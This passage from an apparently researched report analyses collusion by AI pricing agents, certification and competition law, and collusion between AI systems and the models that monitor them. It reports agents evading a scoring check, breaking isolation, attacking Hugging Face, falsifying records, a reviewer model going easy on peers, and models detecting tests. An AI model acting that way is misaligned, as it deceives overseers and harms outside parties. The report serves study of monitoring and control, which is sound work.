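Applying the method to pricing agents would probably mean counting underlying models as well as companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's proposed model registries would make this easier. Such a count could mislead in both directions. Two agents running the same model bid almost independently in this experiment, so treating them as one would exaggerate concentration. Gemini and Claude would count as two, but they reached the highest profit gain of any combination in the four-seller market of *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

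### Can an auditor read the agent's reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they choose a price. Two experiments suggest that reading this reasoning is an unreliable way for auditors to detect a plan to collude, though neither is conclusive.

Lee and Park ran nine models in markets with two firms and eight of them in markets with three. To check whether the models described their own pricing accurately, they had another language model list the causal claims in each agent's reasoning, such as a claim that its rival's price affected its profit. They then used statistical tests to find which of these influences were visible in the market data. They also compared the models' stated intent with their prices. They labelled each round's reasoning as cooperative, competitive or neutral based on its wording, and each price as above, below or close to the rival's last price.

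| Model | Profit gain, two firms | Profit gain, three firms | Match between stated and actual influences (0 to 1) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
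| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The last two columns come from the two-firm markets. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately, but still earned well above the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the most and described the influences on its prices poorly. Across all nine models, the accuracy of these descriptions had no clear relation to profit gain. An auditor who investigated only agents with misleading explanations would therefore have ignored GPT-5.

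The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring of reasoning "cannot detect" collusion is stronger than these results support. An auditor would normally look for signs of cooperation in the reasoning, not for inaccurate accounts of cause and effect. The two Claude models wrote about cooperating and then priced accordingly, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have spotted this from the reasoning alone. None of the six open models used cooperative language, and most earned less than the competitive profit. A simple search for such language might have detected collusion fairly well.

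The measurements are also rough. Each model had six to ten runs per market size, always against copies of itself. Two sellers that keep matching each other's high price would count as neutral, although a successful cartel behaves that way. The two-firm profit gains are probably too high. Lee and Park give competitive and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316 per customer, but the correct values for this market are 0.223 and 0.338. The error could explain why one of their averages is above 1, which should be impossible. If they used the printed values, the correct profit gains would be about 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The three-firm benchmarks are close to correct, so the error doesn't undermine the finding that these three models all earned more than the competitive profit in that market.

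The other experiment, in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, directly tested whether a reader can recognise collusive reasoning. Riemer and colleagues gave the steered DeepSeek model's reasoning to a judge model and asked it whether the agent was colluding.

| Steering | Profit gain | Judge's average probability of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards competition | 0.01 | 32.4% |
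| None | 0.44 | 34.3% |
| Strongly towards collusion | 0.78 | 33.7% |

The judge did not detect the sellers' shift from almost perfect competition to the strongest collusion in the study. Because this judge was a copy of the same small model, the researchers repeated the test with a panel of seven judges, including much larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. None of them detected the shift either. When the judges gave scores from 1 to 10 instead, the scores fell slightly as collusion increased, though this could have been chance.

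The researchers produced the collusion by changing the model's activations, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary agents. This method may alter a model's prices without altering its reasoning, even if the two normally change together. When explicitly told to collude, the model did reason noticeably differently. The agent also had only 7 billion parameters, and larger models may depend more on their written reasoning. Human readers only spot-checked the judges' work, because each condition produced about 12,000 pieces of reasoning, each thousands of tokens long.

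Together, the experiments support using an agent's written reasoning as grounds to investigate a firm, but not to clear it. If an agent writes about keeping prices up together with its rival, it deserves a closer look. But an agent that writes only about attracting customers may still be overcharging them, and its prices and sales are better evidence.

### What does a pass prove?

Hartline and colleagues' audit judges the prices a seller charged in one run, not the algorithm that produced them. They imagine a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They argue that any audit based only on market data has this limit, because the data don't show what the algorithm would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

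A pass therefore doesn't establish that a seller has no propensity to collude, and it is even weaker evidence that the seller lacks the ability. For example, suppose two sellers always charged the average price that the DeepSeek model charged when steered towards competition. By the demand formula, each would have a regret of about 0.01 a round, so they could pass a strict audit if their prices varied enough for the audit to work. At the model's average price when steered towards collusion, the regret would be about 2.9, although the model's ability to collude was the same.

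The same holds for an agent that competes only because its rival keeps undercutting it, or because it can't yet see its rival's prices. A firm that has passed audits for years may fail one within a week of changing its agent's instructions or meeting a different competitor. An authority that relies on these audits would have to repeat them for as long as the agent is in use, whether or not the law obliges firms to cooperate.

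A failed audit can provide more evidence about an agent's ability to collude than a passed one. If a seller has high regret and earns well above the competitive profit, and the auditor is confident about the seller's costs, then the seller's agent has probably managed to keep prices up in at least one real market. Evidence that an agent cannot collude would have to come from a capability evaluation rather than an audit.

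## Should competition authorities certify AI agents before they set prices?

If firms had to obtain a certificate for a pricing agent, an authority could demand evidence about the agent before it reached any customers. US and EU competition law have no general requirement of this kind. Both depend largely on finding an agreement between firms, and pricing agents may be able to keep prices high without one.

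### Why is tacit collusion mostly lawful?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) explains that courts applying these laws look for a "meeting of minds", and that US courts almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. In a typical cartel, firms communicate, then adopt a strategy that rewards high prices and punishes low ones, and prices rise. Only the communication is illegal, so firms that arrive at the same strategy and prices without communicating have broken no law.

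Suppose a petrol station raises its price by five cents and the station across the road follows that afternoon. Wholesale prices may have risen for both, or the first station may have been inviting the second to stop competing. A court would see the same two price changes either way. Judge Stephen Breyer, whom Harrington quotes, called the second kind of pricing undesirable but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

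*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* gives another reason the law tolerates tacit collusion, which is that people find it difficult, partly because sellers who can't talk to each other have trouble settling on a price. If tacit collusion is rare and soon breaks down, customers lose little when it stays lawful. But if AI agents could sustain it reliably, customers could overpay in many markets at once without any firm breaking the law.

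Managers might not know that their pricing software is colluding. Harrington imagines two online booksellers that each buy learning software because its developer promises higher profits. Neither manager understands the software or knows that the other has bought some. A company is liable for a cartel its employees form, even against its instructions, but Harrington doubts that a court would find a meeting of minds between two programs. Some lawyers reply that programmers can make software comply with the Sherman Act, but Harrington thinks it already complies if it coordinates only through its prices, as people legally can. The US Justice Department similarly wrote in 2017 that firms that independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable.

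### Harrington's ban on certain strategies

Software may also weaken Breyer's reason for tolerance, because authorities can, at least in principle, inspect a program's strategy in a way they can't inspect a manager's thoughts. Harrington therefore proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not anyone made an agreement.

He illustrates this with two sellers who each charge a low or a high price. Each earns 2 if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Suppose the sellers use programs that respond to any undercutting by charging the low price forever. By the stability condition used earlier, these programs can keep prices high if they give next round's profit a weight of at least (6 − 4) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.5.

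In this tiny market, Harrington would ban any program whose price depends on its rival's past prices. A seller could still charge the high price, but couldn't use its prices to reward or punish its rival. He doesn't suggest this exact rule for real markets, where a rival's past prices also help a seller predict demand.

Researchers would have to find out which properties to ban. Harrington suggests running learning algorithms in simulated markets, comparing those that end up colluding with those that compete, and then running them again with the suspicious properties forbidden. A good ban would lower collusive prices without distorting competitive ones. He judges a proposed ban by

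likelihood ratio = share of collusive algorithms caught ÷ share of competitive algorithms caught

A ban that caught 80 per cent of collusive algorithms and 4 per cent of competitive ones would be 20 times as likely to catch a collusive algorithm as a competitive one. Harrington is fairly hopeful of finding such a ban because the main benefits of pricing software don't depend on punishing rivals. The software estimates demand, reacts quickly to changes in cost or stock, and can tailor prices to individual customers, which makes it harder for rivals to monitor one another.

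To enforce the ban, an authority could read the program's code or feed it invented market data and observe its prices. Reading the code might work for a Q-learning program, whose strategy is a table, but not for a large neural network. To test a neural network, the authority could hold costs and demand fixed, change only the rival's last price, and record the response. But a program that matches a price cut the same day may be punishing its rival or simply competing for customers. The test would need to follow prices for several rounds to tell the two apart, and even then the ratio might be much lower than 20.

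Harrington thinks the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce such a ban under its power to stop "unfair methods of competition", which doesn't require an agreement. *Is artificial intelligence the future of the cartel?* (2016), a newspaper account of his ideas, adds that firms would have to check their own pricing software and that the law could stop suppliers from developing software that leads to cartel prices.

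His ban targets what a program would do if a rival undercut it, which is a propensity. A program that could learn to punish its rivals but hasn't done so would pass. The ban would also miss sellers that keep prices high without punishing anyone, as the Gemini sellers in Lee's markets mostly did.

### What would a certificate test?

Riemer and colleagues agree with Harrington about simulations but not about looking inside the agent. In their experiments, an agent's written reasoning gave no reliable sign of collusion, and its instructions didn't reveal what it would do either. They conclude that authorities should presume that a firm using a reasoning agent to set prices intends to collude. The firm would have to show through realistic tests that the agent's behaviour doesn't undermine competition.

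They outline four principles for the tests:

1. The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
2. Testers score prices and profits and ignore what the agent says about its intentions. Low profits are not enough, since the agent must also price sensibly near the competitive level.
3. The agent faces copies of itself as well as sellers known to collude or compete.
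4. The certificate covers a fixed prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's activations make it void, much as modifying a product can void its safety certificate.

The second and third principles need some care when combined. Suppose the agent faces a scripted seller that always charges the joint-monopoly price of $1.925 in the standard pricing game. If the agent simply maximized its profit in each round, it would charge about $1.66 and earn about 41.2. Its profit gain would be (41.2 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30), or about 1.65, which is higher than a perfect cartel's, even though it was undercutting its rival. But if two copies of the agent played each other, a price of $1.66 would suggest collusion. The pass mark therefore has to depend on the other seller.

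These tests measure default behaviour, not capability. Testers don't try to elicit the most collusion an agent can manage, and the fixed prompt excludes the methods they would use to do so. A model that developers have steered towards competition could pass while still being able to collude. The agent only has to show that it can find a competitive price.

A certificate could be narrow, covering one product, prompt, price range and region, or broad, covering a model in many uses. Riemer and colleagues find it encouraging that their steering method worked at different price scales and on models from another family. But a few lines of instructions had a large effect on GPT-4's prices, so a broad certificate could easily cover a prompt that raises them. A narrow certificate would be more reliable, but a shop that rewrites its agent's instructions every month would need a new one every month.

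An agent might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Riemer and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road. They suggest using probes to estimate from a model's activations whether it has detected a test, then steering it to behave as it would in real use. The test would then give a more realistic measure of the agent's propensity to collude, but it still wouldn't measure its capability to do so.

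### What have lawmakers and courts done?

California changed its antitrust law in October 2025. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price.

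The conspiracy rule changes little for tacit collusion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cartwright Act* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes the rule as clarifying existing law. The coercion rule goes further because it doesn't require an agreement, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out. The statute doesn't define coercion, but legislative materials suggest that it includes penalising firms that refuse a recommended price. Alston & Bird also notes that shared tools using only public data are not exempt.

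Two supermarkets whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's prices might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break these rules only if someone conspired or used coercion. The law is less likely to apply to a firm that builds its own tool. Paul, Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* quotes a statement that proprietary tools remain unaffected.

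California also made it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help customers whose only evidence at first is that prices rose together, though they would still have to prove the conspiracy to win.

The largest recent US dispute concerned RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department, the software relied on confidential data that competing landlords shared, and some of its features limited rent cuts. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would

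- stop using competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents
- train its models only on confidential data at least 12 months old
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- accept a court-appointed monitor.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and the state's separate case was still active, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A federal court in Tennessee has also approved settlements of nearly $360 million in renters' litigation against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

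These outcomes have little relevance to independent agents. Lawyers call an arrangement like the one alleged against RealPage "hub and spoke", because competitors coordinate through a shared intermediary. Ezrachi and Stucke, two competition-law scholars, found general agreement that such an intermediary could facilitate price-fixing. The GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' study had no intermediary and shared no confidential data. Most of the RealPage terms restrict affordances, such as access to data. The term on features that limited rent cuts is closer to Harrington's ban, since it concerns how the software sets prices. None of the terms requires a test of whether the software can collude.

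The conduct alleged in an FTC complaint against Amazon is closer to tacit collusion. Riemer and colleagues cite the complaint as an example of the agency examining algorithms meant to get competitors to raise their prices.

### A merger test that doesn't ask about intent

EU merger control already deals with tacit collusion before it happens. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying its rival First Choice because it expected the three remaining large operators to restrict the supply of package holidays without any agreement. An EU court overturned the decision in 2002 because the Commission hadn't proved its case. The court set out three conditions for predicting that a merger will lead to tacit coordination, all of which also apply to markets with pricing agents.

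| Airtours condition | What would help pricing agents meet it |
|---|---|
| Each firm can see whether the others are keeping to the common policy | Prices that competitors can read online at any time |
| Firms have a lasting reason to keep to it, because the others can retaliate | Agents that can answer a price cut within minutes |
| Outside competitors and customers can't undo it | High costs of entry and few alternatives for customers |

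*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists similar conditions and gives examples of what happens when one of them fails. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, then launched low-cost brands to compete with it. In container shipping, the Commission made companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices but did not fine them. Each company was then less certain of what the others would do.

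The comparison supports acting on what firms could do, since the Commission doesn't need evidence that anyone intends to coordinate. But the Airtours conditions mostly describe the market rather than the firms' skill, so they resemble affordances more than capabilities. Two agents that can't price competently could meet all three conditions and still fail to collude. An authority that adapted the test to AI would have to add a condition about the agents' ability to reach and keep an arrangement.

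Airtours is a good precedent for preventing collusion, but a poor one for holding firms liable for it. A merger is a single event that the Commission can compare with the market before it, and a firm whose merger is blocked hasn't been found guilty of anything. The Commission also has to prove its prediction, whereas certification would put the burden of proof on firms.

*Artificial intelligence*, a paper by the law firm CMS, suggests that authorities may tighten merger control to prevent market conditions that favor AI coordination. If AI agents can keep prices high among more sellers than people can, authorities might worry about mergers that leave as many as four or five competitors.

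### Is certification worth its costs?

Riemer and colleagues answer four objections to their proposal, including that collusion in simple simulated markets may not occur in real ones. They reply that nobody knows the demand function of a real market, so researchers can measure collusion properly only in simulations. They also argue that real markets help sellers to coordinate, for example through predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors. The first argument is sound, but the second is selective, because real markets can also have features that hinder coordination, such as secret discounts, unequal costs and new entrants. When Keppo and colleagues hid a rival's past prices from one of two sellers, prices fell sharply.

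Another objection is that existing law can adapt, since courts already use economic evidence to infer coordination. Riemer and colleagues answer that some markets have high prices for innocent reasons, so judging firms by prices alone would either miss collusion or punish lawful conduct. This is a good argument against relying on prices alone, but it doesn't show that agents must be certified before deployment. An authority could instead wait until prices look suspicious and then test the agent, as Harrington proposes, and would have to test far fewer agents.

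Developers and competitive markets might also solve the problem without regulation. Riemer and colleagues doubt this, because a firm gains from an agent that raises its profits even if customers suffer. In the market they studied, fines set by another copy of the sellers' model reduced the profit gain only from 0.44 to 0.39. But GPT-5.4 priced competitively when told to avoid collusion, so presuming that every reasoning agent colludes seems too broad.

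The remaining objection is that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully watch their competitors and respond. Riemer and colleagues call the comparison a category error, because the law tolerates tacit collusion by people only because it is rare or impossible to prove. If tacit collusion is much easier for agents, that is a reason to judge their conduct more strictly, for instance by not requiring proof that they communicated. But a firm shouldn't be punished because its agent could collude if the agent in fact competes, just as a shop may employ a manager who knows how cartels work.

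Liability for ability alone would also catch too many agents that do not collude. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pricing agents collude. A test of behaviour with Harrington's ratio of 20 might catch 80 of them and 36 of the 900 that compete, so about 69 per cent of those caught would be colluding. If most skilled agents are able to collude, a test of ability might catch 95 of the colluders and 810 of the others. The ratio would then be barely above 1, and only about 10 per cent of those caught would be colluding, roughly the same share as if the authority had chosen agents at random.

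Firms would have reason to replace the 810 wrongly caught agents with less skilled ones. Customers might then lose the benefits of accurate demand forecasts and quick price changes, and could pay more because weak models sometimes overcharge by mistake. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy sanctions could also make agents avoid useful cooperation, such as two delivery firms sharing their half-empty vans. They add that a developer could escape a sanction on one model by releasing a slightly altered version under a new name. Certification has the same weakness unless the rules limit how much a model can change before it needs a new test.

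Ability is more useful for deciding which agents to test. An authority could require certificates only in markets that meet the Airtours conditions, and only for agents able to exploit them. Two petrol chains whose agents check each other's prices every minute would then each need a certificate, but a village bakery that uses an agent to price its bread would not.

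## When one AI system monitors another, which measure should its designers rely on?

Certification assumes that the examiner is independent of the agent being tested. But AI developers also use models as examiners, and a model might collude with the one it examines. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, has a mode in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen. The reviewer may even be a copy of the model it reviews, since a developer often wants its most capable model for both jobs. If the two coordinate, the check fails even though it appears in the records.

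### Why assume the worst?

In an invented example, a coding model puts a deliberate flaw into one in every 10,000 changes it makes, and a checking model has found 95 per cent of the flaws in its tests. Over a million changes, the coding model plants 100 flaws. A checker that reports every flaw it finds misses about 5 of them. A checker that colludes with the coding model lets all 100 through, and it could have the same test score because the tests measured how well it finds flaws when it isn't colluding.

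A designer who could verify the checker's intentions would know which of these numbers to expect. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the premise that current methods can't guarantee that a model's goals match human intentions. It calls collusion the key challenge for any monitor that its designers don't trust. Designers in this position often assume that both models would collude if they could, so they rely mainly on measures of whether the models are capable of it.

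This assumption would be unfair as a rule of liability, but it is easier to defend when a developer applies it to its own checker. If the developer is wrong about the checker's intentions, the main result is some unnecessary caution.

### Could not, or would not?

Developers can set out their reasons for trusting a check in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024 and wanted them, ideally, to end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A safety case for a checking model can argue that the two models can't collude (inability) or that they wouldn't (disposition).

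| | Inability argument | Disposition argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The models could not coordinate unnoticed, even if they tried | The models would not coordinate, even if they could |
| Evidence needed | Failure under strong elicitation, with the tools and contacts of real use | Honest checking in many situations, including ones where collusion would pay |
| What can undermine it | A more able model, a new channel between the models, better elicitation | Further training, different instructions, a model that behaves well only in tests |

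The inability argument can rest on a lack of skill or a lack of opportunity. To show a lack of skill, a developer would test the abilities that collusion requires. AISI wants research on two of these, namely whether models can recognise their own outputs and whether they can settle on the same strategy without communicating. To show a lack of opportunity, the developer has to show that the models cannot reach each other. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from. Failure to make contact is good evidence of isolation only if the models were really trying.

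The disposition argument depends on evidence about behaviour that testers may never see, because a model may recognise a test or collude only rarely. AISI's response is to develop trustedness evaluations, which measure whether a model can fake good behaviour during training and testing and then act unsafely in use. These evaluations test a capability, but they are meant to support a claim about disposition. If a model can't fake good behaviour in this way, its honest checking in tests probably reflects how it will behave later, but the same test record is much weaker evidence if it can.

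Better models can thus weaken both arguments at once. A new model might learn both to collude unnoticed and to look trustworthy in the same training run, and its developer would then have less evidence of the model's disposition when it needed more. A model could also gain one skill without the other, so a developer would have to test for each.

### When does the inability argument expire?

The argument that models lack the skill to collude holds only until two models can coordinate undetected in deployment. They may have this ability before any test reveals it, so a developer that waits for a clear demonstration has probably waited too long.

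Collusion requires both models to be capable of it, so designers can pair a strong coding model with a checker that is too weak to take part. The argument that the models can't collude may then hold for that pair even after it has failed for two copies of the strong model. However, a weaker checker will usually miss more flaws.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The company has proposed capability limits that a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. The criteria for the first limit centre on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses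 improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If such a technique made two models better at coordinating, the argument that they are unable to collude could stop holding without any change in their perplexity.

Safety arguments based on a model's disposition can also become outdated, sometimes quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the newer model did worse on alignment tests and was less honest with users about what it had done. A safety case based on the older model's honesty would not have applied to the newer one. Disposition can also improve between versions, whereas the skills needed for collusion are likely to keep growing.

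A model changes during training as well as between releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem could invalidate the case.

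The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training supports a disposition argument, and containment supports an inability argument. If the monitor is a model, monitoring alone supports neither. The guidelines call for monitors that catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, but the checker in the example above had a high score and could still have been colluding. The developer would also need a disposition or inability argument for the monitor.

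### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was relying on its agents having no opportunity to collude. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many of them found a way to communicate, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

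The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

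The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's technical report on it, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Late on 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks asked for help in a software repository that all the agents could reach. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

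Most of this work was an attempt to avoid being disqualified for cheating. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they believed that another model would read the record of their work, so they divided into teams to find a way around this check. As part of the same effort, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find information about how the scoring worked, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never had a model read the records, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

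### Capability, propensity and affordance in the incident

The incident is good evidence of capability. Without human help, the agents found partners, assigned work and kept a joint project going for days. METR thinks they reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. The agents also argued, duplicated work and never found a general way past the scorer in the period METR studied. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much was a distraction.

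Agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. A monitor that is a copy of the model it checks would have the same advantage.

There is also evidence of propensity, since nobody had told the agents to work together in this way. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them joined it. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. It also had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several reasons per agent. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following another agent's assignment and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

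Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Self-interest doesn't explain this well, because an agent near the end of its run had no later rounds in which to be rewarded. Other agents did weigh their own interests. One that had proposed a risky experiment called off its own attempt after judging that it had too much to lose.

OpenAI traced part of the tendency to training. It teaches its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that this behaviour spread to unofficial channels. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, unauthorised communication stayed roughly level overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. In preliminary tests after the incident, the tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when OpenAI used the instructions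 and software of its commercial coding product. Propensity therefore depended heavily on the setting, but the test measured break-ins, so it doesn't show that the agents would also have stopped coordinating.

The affordances were a shared repository, tasks that couldn't be solved honestly and, for some agents, enough budget to work for days. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Nobody has rerun the incident with one factor removed at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The reports do show that the agents' isolation had been assumed without being tested, at least against agents this capable.

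### What does the incident show about monitors?

The OpenAI case shows very little about whether a monitor would have colluded. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so no model reviewed the agents' actions before they took them. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation.

People noticed some of the coordination. In May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using another board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. An inability argument that relies on people noticing coordination also needs evidence that they will act on it.

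OpenAI later ran its reviewing model on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These results are encouraging evidence of the monitors' skill, though they are OpenAI's own and partly preliminary. They are weaker evidence about collusion, because the agents had acted without that reviewer present and had no chance to adapt to it or persuade it to help them.

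Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which agents had falsified part of the record, apparently as small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or attempts.

The closest thing to a real case of one model checking another is METR's investigation. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and couldn't have read them in the time available, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. At least 122 of the transcripts came from copies of that model. METR writes that it "cannot rule out" that Sol lied or deliberately misled it, and that reading about agents working together may have made collusion more salient to Sol.

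METR didn't catch Sol lying, but found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of Sol suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change. The cause could be poor judgement, a shared blind spot or leniency towards a fellow agent, but the reader of the summary is misled in each case.

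METR could not argue that its reviewer, Sol, was unable or unwilling to coordinate with other agents, because copies of Sol had shown that they could and sometimes would. But Sol had little strategic reason to protect the agents in the transcripts, since their runs were over and they couldn't return the favour. Only a shared goal or a habit of siding with other agents could have given it a reason. A test of disposition may therefore be more informative for a reviewer that reads finished records than for two models that check each other's work every day. METR could begin by comparing how leniently Sol judged its own copies and the internal model.

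## What would a collusion threshold have to specify?

A developer who knows that two models can collude still needs a threshold to decide what to do about it. A usable threshold has to name the harm it should prevent, the agents to test, the baseline for comparison and the level at which someone must act. It also needs a response that the developer or authority has chosen in advance, and a safety margin, because tests often understate what a model can do.

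### Which harm, and which agents?

Overcharging, fraud and failed oversight require different skills, so they need separate thresholds. Two supermarkets' agents can keep prices high without hiding anything, but a checking model that covers up another model's faults has to hide what it is doing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of risks that suit a frontier developer's framework: the model increases the danger more than existing tools do, the harm is severe and widespread, there is a credible route to it, and it may be sudden or irreversible. For economic damage, the report sets the scale at tens of billions of dollars. Overcharging could cause losses that large. At a price 22 per cent above the competitive level, which Keppo and colleagues found with two sellers, about 18 cents of every dollar spent is overcharge,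 or $10 billion on about $55 billion of spending. But the loss would build up over months, and an authority could step in. A pricing threshold therefore suits a competition authority better than a framework written for sudden catastrophes.

Failed oversight fits such a framework more easily. The Forum's members increasingly agree that frameworks should cover AI systems whose aims conflict with human intentions and which act on those aims, although the field has no established way to assess this.

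The choice of agents can decide the result, as it did for the DeepSeek sellers in Lee's markets. If developers can choose the partners, they can pick ones that make their model look harmless, so the threshold should specify a panel of partners and count the highest result. It should also specify the length of a run. Keppo and colleagues' mixed pair of larger and smaller models took 458 rounds on average to settle on a high price, so a test that stopped at 300 would usually have ended too soon.

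In a fraud test, the tester also has to choose which model plays the victims. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the Shanghai fraud experiment. Fraudsters played by DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11 per cent of users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, 4 per cent of those played by the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1 per cent of those played by DeepSeek-V3. Real people may be easier or harder to fool than any of these models.

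### Compared with what, and how much?

Developers use two kinds of baseline, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A fixed baseline compares every model with the state of the world in a chosen year, such as 2023. A marginal baseline measures what a model adds to the tools people already have. The fixed kind is clearer, but it can penalise a careful developer whose competitors ignore it. The marginal kind allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If a rule let each new model raise the profit gain by up to 0.05 above the best existing model, ten releases could raise it by 0.5 without any breaking the rule.

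In pricing, a third option is to compare agents with people, since the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that it is difficult. Lee cites Werner (2021) and Kasberger and colleagues (2026), who compare algorithms with people in experimental markets.

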